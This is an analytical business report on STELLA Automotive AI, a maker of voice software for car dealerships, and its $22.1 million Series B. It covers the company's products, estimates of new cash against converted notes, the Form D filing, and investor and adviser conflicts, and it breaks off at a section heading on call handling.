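# STELLA Automotive AI's $22.1 Million Series B

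## What did STELLA announce, and what does the company do?

STELLA Automotive AI is a US company that sells software to car dealerships. The software answers their phones, books service appointments and contacts past customers, work that receptionists and call staff would otherwise do. On 3 August 2026, the company announced that it had closed a $22.1 million Series B, its second major sale of shares to investors. Maroone USA, which owns several car dealerships and uses the software, led the round. The Presidio Group, a merchant bank that specializes in car retailing, was STELLA's exclusive financial adviser.

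In *STELLA Automotive AI gains $22.1M in Series B financing*, Zulovich (2026) reported the news the next day for the trade publication Auto Remarketing, based on a release from Presidio. The stated purposes of the funding were commercial expansion, sales and marketing ("go-to-market initiatives") and continued product development. These are common goals for a young software company, and they came without amounts, dates or targets. Rich Sands, STELLA's chief executive, added only that the company meant to reach new clients and keep investing in new capabilities. The $22.1 million combined new cash with convertible notes, which were earlier loans to the company that turned into shares in the round.

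Startups usually raise money by selling shares in a series of rounds, often starting with a small seed round and followed by Series A, Series B and later letters. In each lettered round the company issues new shares, which reduces the percentage that existing owners hold. The share price also sets a value on the whole company. If investors pay $20 million for new shares that make up a fifth of the company, the company is worth $100 million at that price. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms, usually invests one of the largest sums, and often takes a seat on the board. Other investors then decide whether to join on the same terms. STELLA has followed the usual order. The Presidio Group announced the close of STELLA's seed round in May 2023 and a $19.7 million Series A a year later.

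### The company and the people who run it

STELLA began as a product of Telepathy Labs, a Florida developer of voice and chatbot software for large businesses. The firm moved into car retailing in late 2020, when it saw that it could automate booking service appointments. It tried the idea at Bayside BMW, a dealership in the New York suburbs, from March 2021, and announced the commercial launch in February 2022 (Telepathy Labs, 2022). Josselyn Boudett founded both businesses. According to AICPA's *Josselyn Boudett*, a speaker biography from the US accountants' professional body, she was previously a director at Lucent, the telecoms company, and then spent two decades in the patent field, where she founded a search-technology firm.

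Later in 2022 Telepathy Labs made STELLA a separate business. The company was incorporated in Delaware in 2022 and has its principal place of business in Tampa, Florida, according to Stella Automotive AI's *Form D*, the short notice that a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling securities privately. Sands signed the form on 16 June 2026. STELLA initially held an exclusive license to Telepathy Labs' conversational software, according to Creative Collaboration's *Stella Automotive AI hires Rich Sands as CEO* (2023). The 2026 announcement describes the AI as "proprietary", but does not make clear whether STELLA still relies on that license or has built a replacement.

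Sands replaced Boudett as chief executive on 26 May 2023. He had worked at Ford, Microsoft and the market-research firm J.D. Power, and STELLA Automotive AI's *STELLA™ Automotive AI Announces Rich Sands as Chief Executive Officer* (2023) also introduced him as a strategic adviser to Presidio. Boudett stayed on as chair, and a conference program still listed her in that role in October 2024. She had apparently left the board by June 2026, since the company's Form D, which must name all directors and executive officers, does not list her.

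Most of the senior team joined recently. Bob Haeffner became chief financial officer in January 2025 (STELLA Automotive AI, 2025). That September, the company named Fred Seidelman chief technology officer to oversee technology strategy, new products and the platform's capacity to grow (STELLA Automotive AI, 2025). Seidelman came from the marketing agency MRM, where he ran a department of 450 people, and had earlier helped build the car-credit platform RouteOne, a joint venture of several carmakers' finance arms. In late August 2026, a few weeks after the financing, the company hired another MRM executive, Jennifer Powell, as vice president of operations, according to Auto Remarketing's *STELLA Automotive AI hires new VP of operations*.

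### Why a dealership's phone matters

*US Auto Dealers* (Whiston and Huang, 2026), an industry survey for the research firm Morningstar, lists four sources of revenue for a US new-car dealership: new vehicles, which the dealer sells under a franchise agreement with a carmaker; used vehicles of any brand; finance and insurance; and parts and service. Car owners must bring warranty repairs to a franchised dealer, but the service department competes with independent garages for all other work.

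A service visit often starts with a phone call. The person who answers may be a receptionist, a service adviser or a member of the business development center (BDC), the team that answers and makes customer calls and sets appointments. That person asks what the car needs and finds an opening in the service scheduler, the software that holds the department's appointment slots. When the car arrives, an adviser opens a repair order, which sets out the work, and technicians carry it out. The dealer management system (DMS), the dealership's central software, holds customer, vehicle, repair and accounting records. To do the BDC's job, a machine therefore has to talk with callers and find and reserve slots in the scheduler. It works better if it can also look up the caller's car and past repairs.

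The volume is large for a business of this size. The National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) counted 16,990 franchised dealerships in its *2025 Annual Financial Profile of America's Franchised New-Car Dealerships*. The average dealership had 65 employees, including 16 technicians, and wrote 16,252 repair orders in the year, or about 54 a day over 300 working days. Some of those orders are for the dealership's own stock and involve no customer, but many customers call more than once, to change an appointment or ask whether the car is ready.

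Service also accounts for a much larger share of dealerships' profit than of their sales. According to NADA, service and parts brought in $164.6 billion in 2025, about 13% of dealerships' sales. But Whiston and Huang put the gross margin on service, the part of each sales dollar left after direct costs, at 45% to 55%, compared with mid-single digits for new vehicles. At AutoNation, one of the largest dealership groups, service supplies just under half of gross profit. CDG News (2026), using data partly from Presidio, reported that service supplied more than 52% of dealerships' gross profit in 2025. CBT News' *Dealers turn to fixed ops as vehicle sales soften* puts average gross profit from parts and service at $5 million per dealership. NADA's average for parts and service sales is $9.7 million, which implies a margin of about 52%. That is within Whiston and Huang's range, although the figures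 may not all cover the same dealerships.

Pied Piper, a firm that measures how well dealerships treat customers, gives a higher figure. Auto Success' *MileOne Autogroup Ranks Highest in Pied Piper 2026 Dealer Service Scheduling Study* (2026) puts aftersales (service and parts) at 70% to 80% of dealer groups' operating profit, which is what remains after overheads and direct costs. Aftersales could plausibly make up half of gross profit but three quarters of operating profit, because selling cars takes a lot of advertising and commission. But the operating-profit share depends on how a dealership divides shared costs between departments, and Pied Piper names no source for its range. The gross-profit figures are more reliable, and they are enough to show why a dealer would pay for help with service calls.

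About two thirds of service customers still prefer to book by phone, according to Pied Piper, though online booking grows every year. Customers tend to go online for routine maintenance such as an oil change and to call about more complicated problems. If that pattern holds, the remaining calls will on average be harder for both people and software to handle than today's calls.

NADA's figures also allow a rough estimate of what a missed call costs. The average customer repair order brings in $494 in service and parts sales, or roughly $220 to $270 in gross profit at Morningstar's margins. The dealership loses that amount only if the caller goes elsewhere, which has become more common. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Your next oil change is becoming a bigger part of car dealers’*, cites a survey by the consultancy Ducker Carlisle in which 42% of Americans named a chain such as Jiffy Lube or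 Meineke as their main service provider in 2025, up from 20% in 2020. Dealers' service and parts sales still grew by 48% over the same five years. Measuring from 2020, a pandemic year, overstates that growth; from 2019 it is about 36%, before adjusting for inflation.

### From answering calls to making them

STELLA's first product, Service Booking, handled only the narrowest part of the BDC's job. It answered on the first ring, used the caller's number to guess which vehicle needed work, and set, confirmed or changed the appointment. It could transfer other requests to an employee. Telepathy Labs, which sells the software and developed it at Bayside BMW, said in the launch announcement that it was booking more than 400 appointments a month there and managing over 60% of the BDC's service calls. For comparison, the average US dealership writes about 1,350 repair orders a month. The company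 also said that "dozens" of franchised dealerships were already using the software.

Two weeks later, the company, then still a division of Telepathy Labs, launched a second tool, STELLA Receptionist, for the front desk. Dealers had asked for something to handle all their incoming calls, for sales as well as service, according to STELLA Automotive AI's *STELLA™ Automotive AI Launches Comprehensive Digital Voice Assistant* (2022). STELLA Receptionist replaced the menu that tells callers to press 1 for sales and 2 for service. It asked "How can I help you?", then answered common questions, routed the call, or took a message and sent a transcript to staff. The company said the software cost less than employees or an outside call center and left the BDC free to make outbound calls.

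In October 2023 STELLA Automotive AI (2023) launched STELLA Reception as the "first ever conversational AI to answer the telephone". That claim seems inconsistent with the company's own Receptionist, which had greeted callers with the same question 20 months earlier. Newer features included the option to move a caller to text messages, which STELLA Automotive AI (2024) described the following January. The company's two tools for inbound calls have since become its main products. FordDirect's *AI-Powered Customer Engagement Platform*, a product listing for Ford dealers, lists them as STELLA Reception and STELLA Service, and describes the service tool as booking appointments according to the dealer's own rules, job codes and the brand's maintenance guidance.

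Much of the company's work in this period went into connecting its product to other companies' software. STELLA Automotive AI announced a link to one of the main suppliers of dealership systems in *STELLA AI Integrates with Reynolds and Reynolds to Revolutionize the Dealer-Customer Experience*. In August 2024, it announced a link to Dealer-FX in *STELLA AI Announces Partnership with Dealer-FX, Transforming Dealership Service Operations* (2024). Dealer-FX's software runs the service lane, where customers hand over their cars. These links matter commercially because a dealership is unlikely to change its central software to suit a phone tool.

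STELLA moved into outbound contact in January 2025 with AutoPilot, a joint offering with Client Command and Dealer Funnel. Client Command supplied data on people who seemed to be shopping for a car or for service, Dealer Funnel sent the texts and emails, and STELLA's software handled conversations and set appointments. The three partners reported in The Auto Channel's *STELLA AI, Dealer Funnel, and Client Command Unite to Unveil AutoPilot* (2025) that a three-week pilot at two dealerships produced 127 completed repair orders and 12 vehicle sales, and that 88% of the repair orders came from new customers. Two average dealerships would write nearly 1,900 repair orders in three weeks, so 127 is about 7% of that volume.

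It is unclear how many of those orders the campaign caused. The partners counted results by matching the people they had contacted against the dealerships' DMS records afterwards. They reported no comparison group of similar people they had not contacted, and Client Command had selected people who were already in the market, some of whom would have gone to the dealerships anyway.

STELLA now has an outbound product called Catalyst. The company promoted it alongside the Series B as a way to generate demand for service and win back customers who have stopped coming, according to Auto Remarketing.

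### What the company has not published

STELLA has not published its revenue, number of customers or valuation, and private US companies are generally not required to. On its Form D, Stella Automotive AI ticked "Decline to Disclose" instead of a revenue range. The form has no field for a valuation, and nobody can calculate one from the $22.1 million without knowing what percentage of the company the investors received.

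Public information about STELLA Automotive AI's customers is limited to a few vague statements about scale. The February 2022 figure was "dozens" of dealerships. In May 2023 the company cited "tens of thousands" of calls without specifying a period, and in January 2024 it said it had answered "millions of phone calls" during 2023. Neither the August 2026 financing announcement nor the news of Powell's appointment later that month updated these figures. Sands spoke then of continuing to "rapidly expand our operations" but gave no number that an outsider could check.

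## How much of the $22.1 million was new money?

STELLA has not published how much of the total was new cash and how much was converted notes, but probably no more than half was new. Investors had paid for the notes earlier, most likely around December 2024, when STELLA borrowed $11 million. If that whole loan converted, at most $11.1 million of the Series B was new cash. With fairly ordinary loan terms, the figure could be as low as about $7 million.

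Only new cash can pay for the sales push and product work that STELLA announced. The company had probably had the loan money for about 18 months before the Series B. Converting notes into shares still helped its finances, since it no longer has to repay those notes, but the conversion brought in no new cash.

### Notes, then shares, twice over

STELLA has twice borrowed from investors and then sold shares in a round that absorbed the loans. The first loans came in the seed round of May 2023, when the company issued convertible promissory notes to investors including several dealership businesses. The Presidio Group did not give the amount or terms. Boudett, then still in charge, called the round the company's "inaugural investment", which suggests that STELLA had not raised outside money before.

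The $19.7 million Series A followed in May 2024. The Presidio Group again described the sum as a combination of new capital and converted notes without giving the split. The seed notes presumably made up some or all of the converted part, since they were the only notes the company had announced by then. Presidio also called the round "oversubscribed", meaning investors wanted to invest more than the company had set out to raise.

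Seven months later, in December 2024, The Presidio Group announced that STELLA had borrowed again, raising $11 million in convertible loans led by the dealership-software supplier Reynolds and Reynolds. STELLA planned to use the money to bring dealerships onto its software faster, develop its products and expand its team, "including in leadership". Its senior hires in 2025 suggest that it had spent part of the loan well before the Series B. Presidio did not publish the interest rate, the repayment date or the terms on which the loans would convert into shares.

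Those loans are probably the notes that converted in 2026. STELLA took them out after the Series A, so they could not have converted in that round, and it does not appear to have announced any other loans since. But in August 2026 Presidio did not say which notes had converted, and STELLA, as a private company, could have borrowed more from its investors without announcing it.

### What the securities filing adds

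The best independent check on the announced total is the company's Form D. A US company that sells shares must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed financial statements. STELLA used an exemption, Rule 506(b), that lets a company raise any amount privately if it does not advertise the offering and sells almost entirely to accredited investors. Accredited investors are institutions, and individuals who meet tests of wealth, income or professional knowledge. A company that uses the exemption must file its Form D within 15 days of the first sale, according to the SEC (2026).

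On its form, Stella Automotive AI gave the date of first sale as 1 June 2026, the day the first investor made a binding commitment. The company was offering $25,996,596 in shares and had sold $21,994,745 to 29 investors by the time Sands signed the notice on 16 June, leaving $4,001,851 unsold. It set no minimum investment and did not expect the offering to last more than a year. It also said that none of the proceeds would go to its directors, executive officers or promoters. In the copy of the form on Disclosure Quest, the amounts add up and the signature falls on the last day of the 15-day filing window.

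The amount sold is about $105,000 less than the announced $22.1 million. Rounding and a small later sale could easily explain the gap. The filing therefore supports the headline total and shows that investors had committed almost all of the money by mid-June, seven weeks before the company announced that the round had closed.

The Form D also confirms that STELLA was selling shares this time, not taking out more loans under a new name. The company ticked only "Equity" as the type of security, and the form's instructions direct companies to mark convertible debt as "Debt". The filing is better evidence than a press release because it carries a warning that intentional misstatements are federal crimes, although the SEC does not audit the figures or approve the offering.

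The form does not show how much of the $21,994,745 was cash, because it has no field for the split. Companies cannot get confidential treatment for information the form requires, according to the SEC staff's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers on Form D* (2026), so STELLA could not have used it to withhold a required figure. STELLA could have explained the split in the clarification box below the sales figures, but left the box blank.

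When an investor pays with something other than cash, the company enters its own good-faith valuation of the payment on the form, according to SEC staff guidance reproduced by the accounting firm PwC (2009). A noteholder who exchanges notes for shares is paying this way, so the form would show the same amount sold whether an investor wired the company $1 million in June or gave up notes that the company valued at $1 million.

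STELLA's total almost certainly includes converted notes. If the $21,994,745 had all been cash, converting $11 million of notes would have brought the round to about $33 million, and Presidio would be very unlikely to have announced only $22.1 million. The uneven dollar amounts don't help separate the cash from the converted notes, because either accumulated interest or a share price with several decimal places would produce them.

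The number of investors is a weak clue. According to PwC, companies must count everyone who has bought securities in the offering to date, which would include noteholders who received shares. Going by Presidio's description, at least 19 investors took part in the December 2024 loan. If all of them converted under their own names, at least 19 of the 29 Series B buyers had been lenders. This suggests that existing backers made up most of the round by number, but not necessarily by amount. A lender could also have put in new cash, and a single newcomer could have invested several million dollars.

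The unsold $4 million in shares was probably meant for investors paying cash, because notes from the same financing usually convert together when the company first sells shares in a new round. If the form and the announcement count the money in the same way, STELLA sold only about $0.1 million more before it declared the round closed, leaving it $3.9 million, or 15%, below the maximum it had set. Demand may have been weaker than the company hoped, but companies often set a high maximum to leave room for late investors, so the shortfall is not good evidence that the round went badly.

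No amended notice has come to light, but STELLA may not have needed to file one. The SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017) exempts changes in the amount sold or the number of investors, increases of up to 10% in the size of the offering, and any change after the offering ends. STELLA could have sold the remaining shares, or enlarged the offering to about $28.6 million, without filing again. The evidence that it stopped near $22.1 million comes from the August announcement.

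### How a note turns into shares

With a convertible note, an investor lends a company a sum, called the principal, at interest. Young companies like these notes because they can raise money quickly without first agreeing with investors on what the business is worth. They negotiate that value at the next share sale, when the notes convert into shares at a price based on what the new investors pay.

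Suppose an investor lends a company $100,000 at 8% simple interest, and the company sells shares at $1.00 each 18 months later. STELLA's terms are unknown, so these are only illustrative. The loan accrues $8,000 in interest a year, or $12,000 in total. Companies usually add this interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so the company would owe $112,000. At the full price, that would convert into 112,000 shares.

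Noteholders usually get a lower price than this because they invested earlier, when the company was riskier. With a 20% discount, the investor in the example pays $0.80 a share, so the $112,000 converts into 140,000 shares. The company then cancels the note, and no cash is exchanged. A cash investor in the new round would pay $140,000 for the same number of shares.

The same investment can now be valued in three ways. The company received $100,000 in cash 18 months ago, has cancelled a debt of $112,000, and has issued shares worth $140,000 at the new round's price. All three figures are defensible, but a company that uses the last one reports a larger round than a company that uses the first, even if both received the same amount of cash. The extra $40,000 comes from interest and a discount, which the company covered by issuing more shares, diluting the other owners' stakes.

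Many notes also have a valuation cap, which is the highest company valuation that can be used to set the lender's share price. The cap protects the lender if the company becomes much more valuable before the notes convert. Suppose the price of $1.00 values the company at $50 million before the new investment, and the note has a cap of $30 million. The lender's price is then 30/50 of $1.00, or $0.60, and the $112,000 buys about 186,700 shares. The lender typically gets the lower of the capped and discounted prices. In this example, the cap helps the lender only if it is below $40 million, because a 20% discount already gives a price of $0.80.

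### Estimating the new cash

The same arithmetic gives a range for STELLA if the whole $11 million loan converted and no other notes did. The example's 18 months match the time between the December 2024 announcement and the first sale of Series B shares in June 2026, but its interest rate and discount are assumptions.

| How STELLA counted the notes | Converted notes | New cash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Principal only | $11.0 million | $11.1 million |
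| Principal plus 8% simple interest | $12.3 million | $9.8 million |
| Shares at the full round price, after interest and a 20% discount | $15.4 million | $6.7 million |

On these assumptions, new cash made up between 30% and 50% of the announced total. These figures do not deduct costs, which include a sales commission of about $210,000.

The discount could affect the estimate of new cash much more than the interest rate, but only if STELLA counted the noteholders' shares at the full price. In that case, halving the discount to 10% would raise the estimate from $6.7 million to about $8.4 million. If STELLA instead counted only the principal and interest it cancelled, the discount would not affect the $22.1 million, and a one-percentage-point change in the interest rate would change the estimate by only $165,000.

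A valuation cap could lower the estimate much further. If STELLA's noteholders had converted at 60% of the round price, as in the example with the cap, their shares would have been worth about $20.5 million at the full price, leaving only $1.6 million of new cash. At 8% interest, the conversion price can't have been below about 56% of the full price, because the notes would then have been worth more than the whole $22.1 million, and Presidio said that the round included new capital. The public figures therefore show only that the new cash was more than zero. An estimate near $7 million depends on an ordinary discount and no cap that gave lenders a much lower price.

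The upper limit of $11.1 million assumes that the whole loan converted. If only half of the principal did, and the company counted no interest, new cash could have been as high as $16.6 million. Partial conversion seems less likely, because noteholders in the same financing usually have the same terms, and a share sale of this size would normally trigger conversion for all of them. Any notes that STELLA issued privately in 2025 or early 2026 would lower the upper limit, to $9.1 million if they totaled $2 million, for example. This is a realistic possibility, because companies often take such loans when they need money before a share sale is ready.

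New money most plausibly made up about $7 million to $11 million of the $22.1 million. Any amount in that range would be substantial for STELLA, but even the high end would only about match what the company borrowed in December 2024.

### Why STELLA's rounds do not add up to $52.8 million

STELLA's three announced amounts, $19.7 million, $11 million and $22.1 million, add up to $52.8 million, but this total probably counts the December 2024 loan twice. The loan is included in the $11 million and, if the note later converted, in the $22.1 million as well. Adding the seed notes, if their value were known, would also count money twice, because the Series A figure already includes converted notes.

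A better method is to add only the two share sales, which gives $41.8 million. That counts each converted note once, but still overstates the cash raised if STELLA included interest on the notes or valued discounted shares at full price.

Adding the $11 million that investors lent through notes, the new part of the Series B, and the $19.7 million Series A gives an estimate of the cash raised. The total is $41.8 million if the company counted only the notes' principal in the Series B, $40.5 million if it included the assumed interest, and $37.4 million if it valued the discounted shares at the full price. All three totals are probably still somewhat too high because they treat the whole Series A as cash. The seed notes had been earning interest for about a year by the Series A, if they paid any, and may also have converted at a discount. Without their terms, we can't tell how much of the $19.7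 million was cash.

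## Who owns STELLA, and what follows from customers being investors?

STELLA's known investors are car dealers, the dealership-software supplier Reynolds and Reynolds, and its financial adviser, The Presidio Group. The size of each stake is not public, because private companies do not have to publish a list of their shareholders or include one in Form D. It is also unclear whether Boudett or Telepathy Labs kept shares when STELLA became a separate business. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether dealers together own most of the company.

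Presidio calls the dealers and Reynolds "strategic investors", a term for investors that also do business with the company they back. They can gain from the value of their shares and from using or selling STELLA's software. That makes them useful backers, but it also makes their support harder to interpret as evidence about the product.

### The known investors

The names below come from The Presidio Group's announcements of the seed notes, the Series A and the convertible loan, and from Auto Remarketing's report on the Series B.

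| Financing | Dealers named | Others named |
|---|---|---|
| Seed notes, May 2023 | Maroone USA, Pohanka Automotive Group, Czubay Family Enterprises | The Presidio Group |
| Series A, May 2024 | Qvale, OREMOR, Mills, Bowers, MileOne, Flow, MBB, West Herr, Ford Family Investments | Reynolds and Reynolds |
| Convertible loan, December 2024 | Sheehy Auto Stores, Butler Automotive Group | Reynolds and Reynolds (lead) |
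| Series B, 2026 | Maroone USA (lead) | None |

Ken Czubay, a partner in Phil Smith Auto Group, described Czubay Family Enterprises as his family's "small investment vehicle", according to Creative Collaboration, so the money comes from a dealer's family rather than a dealership group. The Presidio Group listed Ford Family Investments among nine new "strategic dealer investors" and did not link it to the carmaker Ford.

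The list is incomplete. The Presidio Group said more than 15 dealership groups that had already invested also joined the December 2024 loan, but it had named only 12 dealer investors by then, even counting Czubay's family investment vehicle. At least four more groups must have invested. Sheehy and Butler were new investors, so at least 18 dealership groups had backed the company by the end of 2024.

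Most of the dealers who invested are probably also customers, but there is little public evidence. Keith Style, a managing director at Presidio, described dealers in 2024 as "early investors and users" of the technology but didn't say which ones used it. The clearest case is Maroone USA, which Auto Remarketing describes as both an early adopter and an investor.

Maroone USA is also the only Series B investor named in Auto Remarketing's report, although Stella Automotive AI had counted 29 by mid-June. Reynolds's absence is notable because Presidio featured it prominently in both 2024 announcements. Reynolds probably did receive Series B shares without investing more money, since the December 2024 loan seems likely to have converted. Depending on how much it lent, it could hold one of the largest blocks of the new shares.

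Whether Reynolds also invested new cash is unknown. In the Form D, STELLA listed ten states where Presidio's brokerage arm had sought or would seek investors. The list omits Ohio, where Reynolds has its headquarters, which is weak evidence that Reynolds did not invest new cash. But it includes Florida and Texas, where Reynolds has major operations, and Presidio may not have needed to approach a lender whose notes converted automatically.

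### Do customers make good investors?

The main argument for raising money from customers is that it helps STELLA develop its product. Style called the arrangement "a symbiotic relationship that benefits both parties", in which dealers that use the software report problems as they happen, and STELLA improves it and learns what to build next. STELLA made a similar argument in August 2026, adding that investors like Maroone USA give it direct insight into how dealerships work and what their customers expect.

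This is plausible for a product that has to fit into a dealership's daily routine. A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and acts on it. It can sound fluent and still book a brake repair into a slot meant for an oil change, and the service department will notice the error before the software company does. A dealer who owns shares in the company has an extra reason to report the error and wait for a fix instead of canceling. A dealership group can also try the software at one location before extending it to others, which gives STELLA a ready source of new business.

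It is harder to show that ownership adds much beyond what a good customer would provide. Presidio gave no example of a feature that came from an investor. The clearest public example of dealers shaping the product is STELLA Receptionist, which they requested more than a year before the seed round, apparently without needing shares to be heard.

Feedback from investors may also be unrepresentative. Presidio described the dealership groups in the December 2024 loan as large, and large groups are more likely to have central call teams and technology staff. An owner with one dealership may want something cheaper or easier to set up. If STELLA listens mainly to its investors, its product could suit them better than it suits other dealers.

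#### What an investor's praise is worth

When the Series B closed, Michael Maroone, the chief executive of Maroone USA, said his company had "seen firsthand" how STELLA improved customer engagement and productivity at its dealerships. He is well placed to know, but he gave no figures, and he benefits if STELLA's reputation and share value rise. He had also called Sands "the right leader for STELLA" in a June 2023 release from the company.

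Geoffrey Pohanka, chairman of another investor, praised Sands's appointment in the same release. He chaired the National Automobile Dealers Association at the time, according to Auto Remarketing's *Chair & investors cheer Sands becoming STELLA Automotive AI CEO*. The investment was his own group's, though his position at the association might lead readers to take the comment as an endorsement from the wider industry.

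Maroone USA's decision to invest again is better evidence of the software's usefulness than its chief executive's statements. By 2026 the group had been an investor for three years and also used the software, so it knew things about the product that an outside fund would have struggled to learn. It would have been less likely to lead the Series B if its own dealerships had found the software useless. Still, existing investors sometimes invest more to protect their earlier investment, and a customer may want to keep a supplier in business. The size of Maroone USA's investment would help distinguish between these motives, but it is not public.

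The same problem affects the price. A customer that leads a round might accept a higher price than a financial investor would, because it also benefits from the software. It might instead get a lower price, because a young company values a well-known customer's backing. *AI startup Numa raises $45 million to help car dealerships* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the latest round at Numa, a rival, valued the company at $500 million and was led by Blue Cloud Ventures, an investor from outside the car trade. STELLA has named no conventional venture capital fund among its investors. It may have some it has not named, but the public list gives little sign that investors without ties to car retailing have tested its price.

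#### Wider demand and rival dealers

Sales to investors could also make demand look stronger than it is. Dealers that own shares have more reason to buy the product and less reason to drop it, so a company with many such customers could report fast early growth and few cancellations, then struggle to sell to other dealers. STELLA has not published separate figures for customers that own shares and those that don't, which outsiders would need to judge whether this is happening.

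Demand for STELLA seems to extend beyond its investors. The company claimed "dozens" of dealerships as users before the seed round, though some of them may have invested later. The investor groups are also too small a market to support much growth without other customers. If the 18 groups averaged 20 dealerships each (an illustrative figure) and every dealership used STELLA, the total would be 360, or about 2% of the country's franchised dealerships.

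Some of those potential customers compete with STELLA's investors and might hesitate to share call records with a company their competitors partly own. The records show how many people contact a service department, what work they need and how long they wait for an appointment. Owning shares does not normally give an investor access to another customer's records, and STELLA's contracts could prohibit such access. The announcements of its financing rounds do not mention such protections, so a dealer would have to ask STELLA about them.

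### Reynolds is a partner that could become a competitor

Reynolds sells a DMS that STELLA's product has to work with at many dealerships. It first invested in STELLA in the Series A. Three months later, Reynolds launched Spark AI, which it described as a data layer that powers all its AI products (Reynolds and Reynolds, 2024). A data layer brings together records from different programs so that every tool works from the same information. For example, if the sales and service departments have the same customer under different phone numbers, the data layer should combine the two records.

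The two companies then developed Appointment AI together, which Reynolds and Reynolds announced in January 2025, a month after the loan (*Reynolds Partners with STELLA AI to Unveil a Powerful New AI Tool*, 2025). It uses STELLA's conversational technology to answer service calls and book appointments. According to Autosphere's *Reynolds Partners With STELLA AI to Unveil a Powerful New AI Tool*, it recognizes returning customers because it can draw on Spark AI, and it accounts for the workshop's capacity when it offers a time.

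This partnership gives STELLA access to the customer and workshop data that a voice agent needs to do more than take messages. It also gives STELLA access to Reynolds's existing customers, who can buy the tool from a supplier they already use. Both would be hard for a small company to get alone.

In return, STELLA depends on Reynolds and Reynolds, which controls both the data and the customer relationship. *Intelligence at Every Touchpoint*, Reynolds' summary of what it showed at the 2026 dealers' convention, promotes Appointment AI without mentioning STELLA. A dealer might use the tool every day without knowing who supplied the voice technology. If Reynolds replaced that technology with its own, STELLA would lose the business, but the dealer could still see the same product name and bill.

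Reynolds also sells tools that do similar jobs to STELLA's other products.

| Job | STELLA | Reynolds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and route calls | STELLA Reception | Call Routing AI |
| Book service appointments by phone | STELLA Service | Appointment AI |
| Win back past customers | Catalyst | Curator with Engagement AI |

The newest overlap is in outbound contact. Curator analyzes a dealership's data to find sales and service opportunities, and Engagement AI automates the messages that follow. In April 2026, Reynolds and Reynolds (2026) announced that Swickard Auto Group was adopting both to contact customers more proactively. Catalyst has a similar purpose.

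The table may overstate how much Reynolds and STELLA compete, because Reynolds does not say whose technology most of its tools use. STELLA could also be supplying the technology for Call Routing AI, in which case Reynolds would be selling STELLA's work.

Reynolds has been fairly open about its strategy. Its president, Chris Walsh, said in the loan announcement that Reynolds invests in AI "through both development and strategic partnerships". At the time of the Series A, he said the data layer would determine how much dealers benefit from AI. If he is right, the company that owns the data layer is in a stronger position than the one that makes the voice agent, which is one of several tools that can be plugged into that layer.

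Developments in early 2026 fit that view. Reynolds and Reynolds' *Reynolds Unveils Rey, Its Cutting-Edge AI Agent, at NADA 2026* (2026) introduced an agent that can use data and tools from across the company's dealership system to produce reports and make recommendations. A month later, Reynolds and Reynolds (2026) announced that it would bring in call activity from Intermedia, a supplier of business phone systems, so STELLA is not Reynolds' only partner for phone data.

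Reynolds has reasons not to squeeze STELLA too hard. Doing so would reduce the value of its own investment, though outsiders can't tell how much that matters without knowing the size of its stake. A good voice agent is also expensive to build and maintain. STELLA connects to other companies' systems and sells directly to dealers, so it would still have a business if the partnership ended. But dealerships that run on Reynolds's DMS would be difficult to serve well without Reynolds's cooperation, and rival DMS suppliers may be wary of helping a company that Reynolds partly owns.

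### Presidio is an adviser, an investor and a recipient of fees

The Presidio Group has been STELLA's exclusive financial adviser since the product came to market in 2022. It invested in the seed notes in 2023, then advised on the Series A, the December 2024 loan and the Series B. When Sands became STELLA's chief executive in 2023, he was also a strategic adviser to Presidio. Brodie Cobb, Presidio's chief executive, is now one of STELLA's directors.

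Much of Presidio's value to STELLA comes from its contacts. The firm advises dealership groups on buying and selling dealerships, and it credited its "deep relationships within the dealer community" with helping STELLA raise the seed money. This may explain why so many of the investors are dealers. The investor list therefore partly reflects whom Presidio knows, and is weak evidence of how investors in general view the company.

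Presidio Merchant Partners, a registered broker-dealer and Presidio subsidiary, earned a commission on the Series B. STELLA reported a commission of $209,870 on its Form D, about 0.95% of the $21,994,745 it had sold by then. It also reported zero payments to directors and executive officers. The two entries are compatible because commissions have a separate item on the form, and this one went to a firm rather than to Cobb personally.

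The commission is not enough to work out how much of the round was new cash, because Presidio's fee terms are not public. Advisers often charge less, or nothing, on notes that convert, because they have already been paid for arranging the loan. If Presidio charged only on new cash, a fee of 2% would imply $10.5 million of new cash, 3% would imply $7 million and 5% would imply $4.2 million. Presidio could also have charged a fixed sum, or a single low rate on the whole round, in which case the commission would be the same whatever the split between new cash and converted notes.

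The December 2024 loan suggested that new cash was between $6.7 million and $11.1 million. A commission of about 1.9% to 3.1% of the cash would fit that range, so the commission does not help narrow it.

Presidio's several roles do not imply that anyone acted improperly. Merchant banks often invest in companies they advise, and an investment gives the adviser a reason to care about what happens after the deal closes. Delaware law, which governs STELLA's internal affairs, allows a company to do business with a firm connected to one of its directors. It also sets out ways to approve such deals, such as a vote by informed directors who have no stake in them. How STELLA's board handled Presidio's engagement is not public.

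The overlap affects how much weight Presidio's statements deserve. In 2023, Cobb said that STELLA makes dealerships "more efficient and profitable almost overnight", but offered no data. In August 2026, he described the Series B as a sign of growing conviction across the industry. Auto Remarketing's article identified him only as Presidio's chief executive, without mentioning that he had a seat on STELLA's board or that his firm had invested.

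### Who sits on the board

STELLA named five directors on its June 2026 Form D: Cobb, Darin Clay, Steve Derby, Sidney Haider and William Knowles. The form does not require directors' employers or the investors who chose them, so it does not show how many seats the dealers or Reynolds control. A *Sidney Haider* has an author page on Reynolds and Reynolds' blog and has written there about selling car accessories. The shared name does not establish that the blogger and the director are the same person, though Reynolds might well have asked for a board seat when it invested.

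The form lists Sands and Haeffner, the chief financial officer, only as executive officers, not as directors. A startup's chief executive usually sits on the board. Because none of STELLA's directors run the company day to day, they should find it easier to challenge or replace management, but they are not necessarily independent of its investors, suppliers or adviser.

Michael Maroone was not on the board in June either. One of the other directors could represent his company, Maroone USA, or it could have gained a seat after Sands signed the form.

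## How does the software handle a phone call?

STELLA has described what its product does on a call and which dealership systems it connects to, but it has not named the speech and language models it uses. The best guide to the finer steps of a call is how voice agents generally work.

### One call, from ring to confirmation

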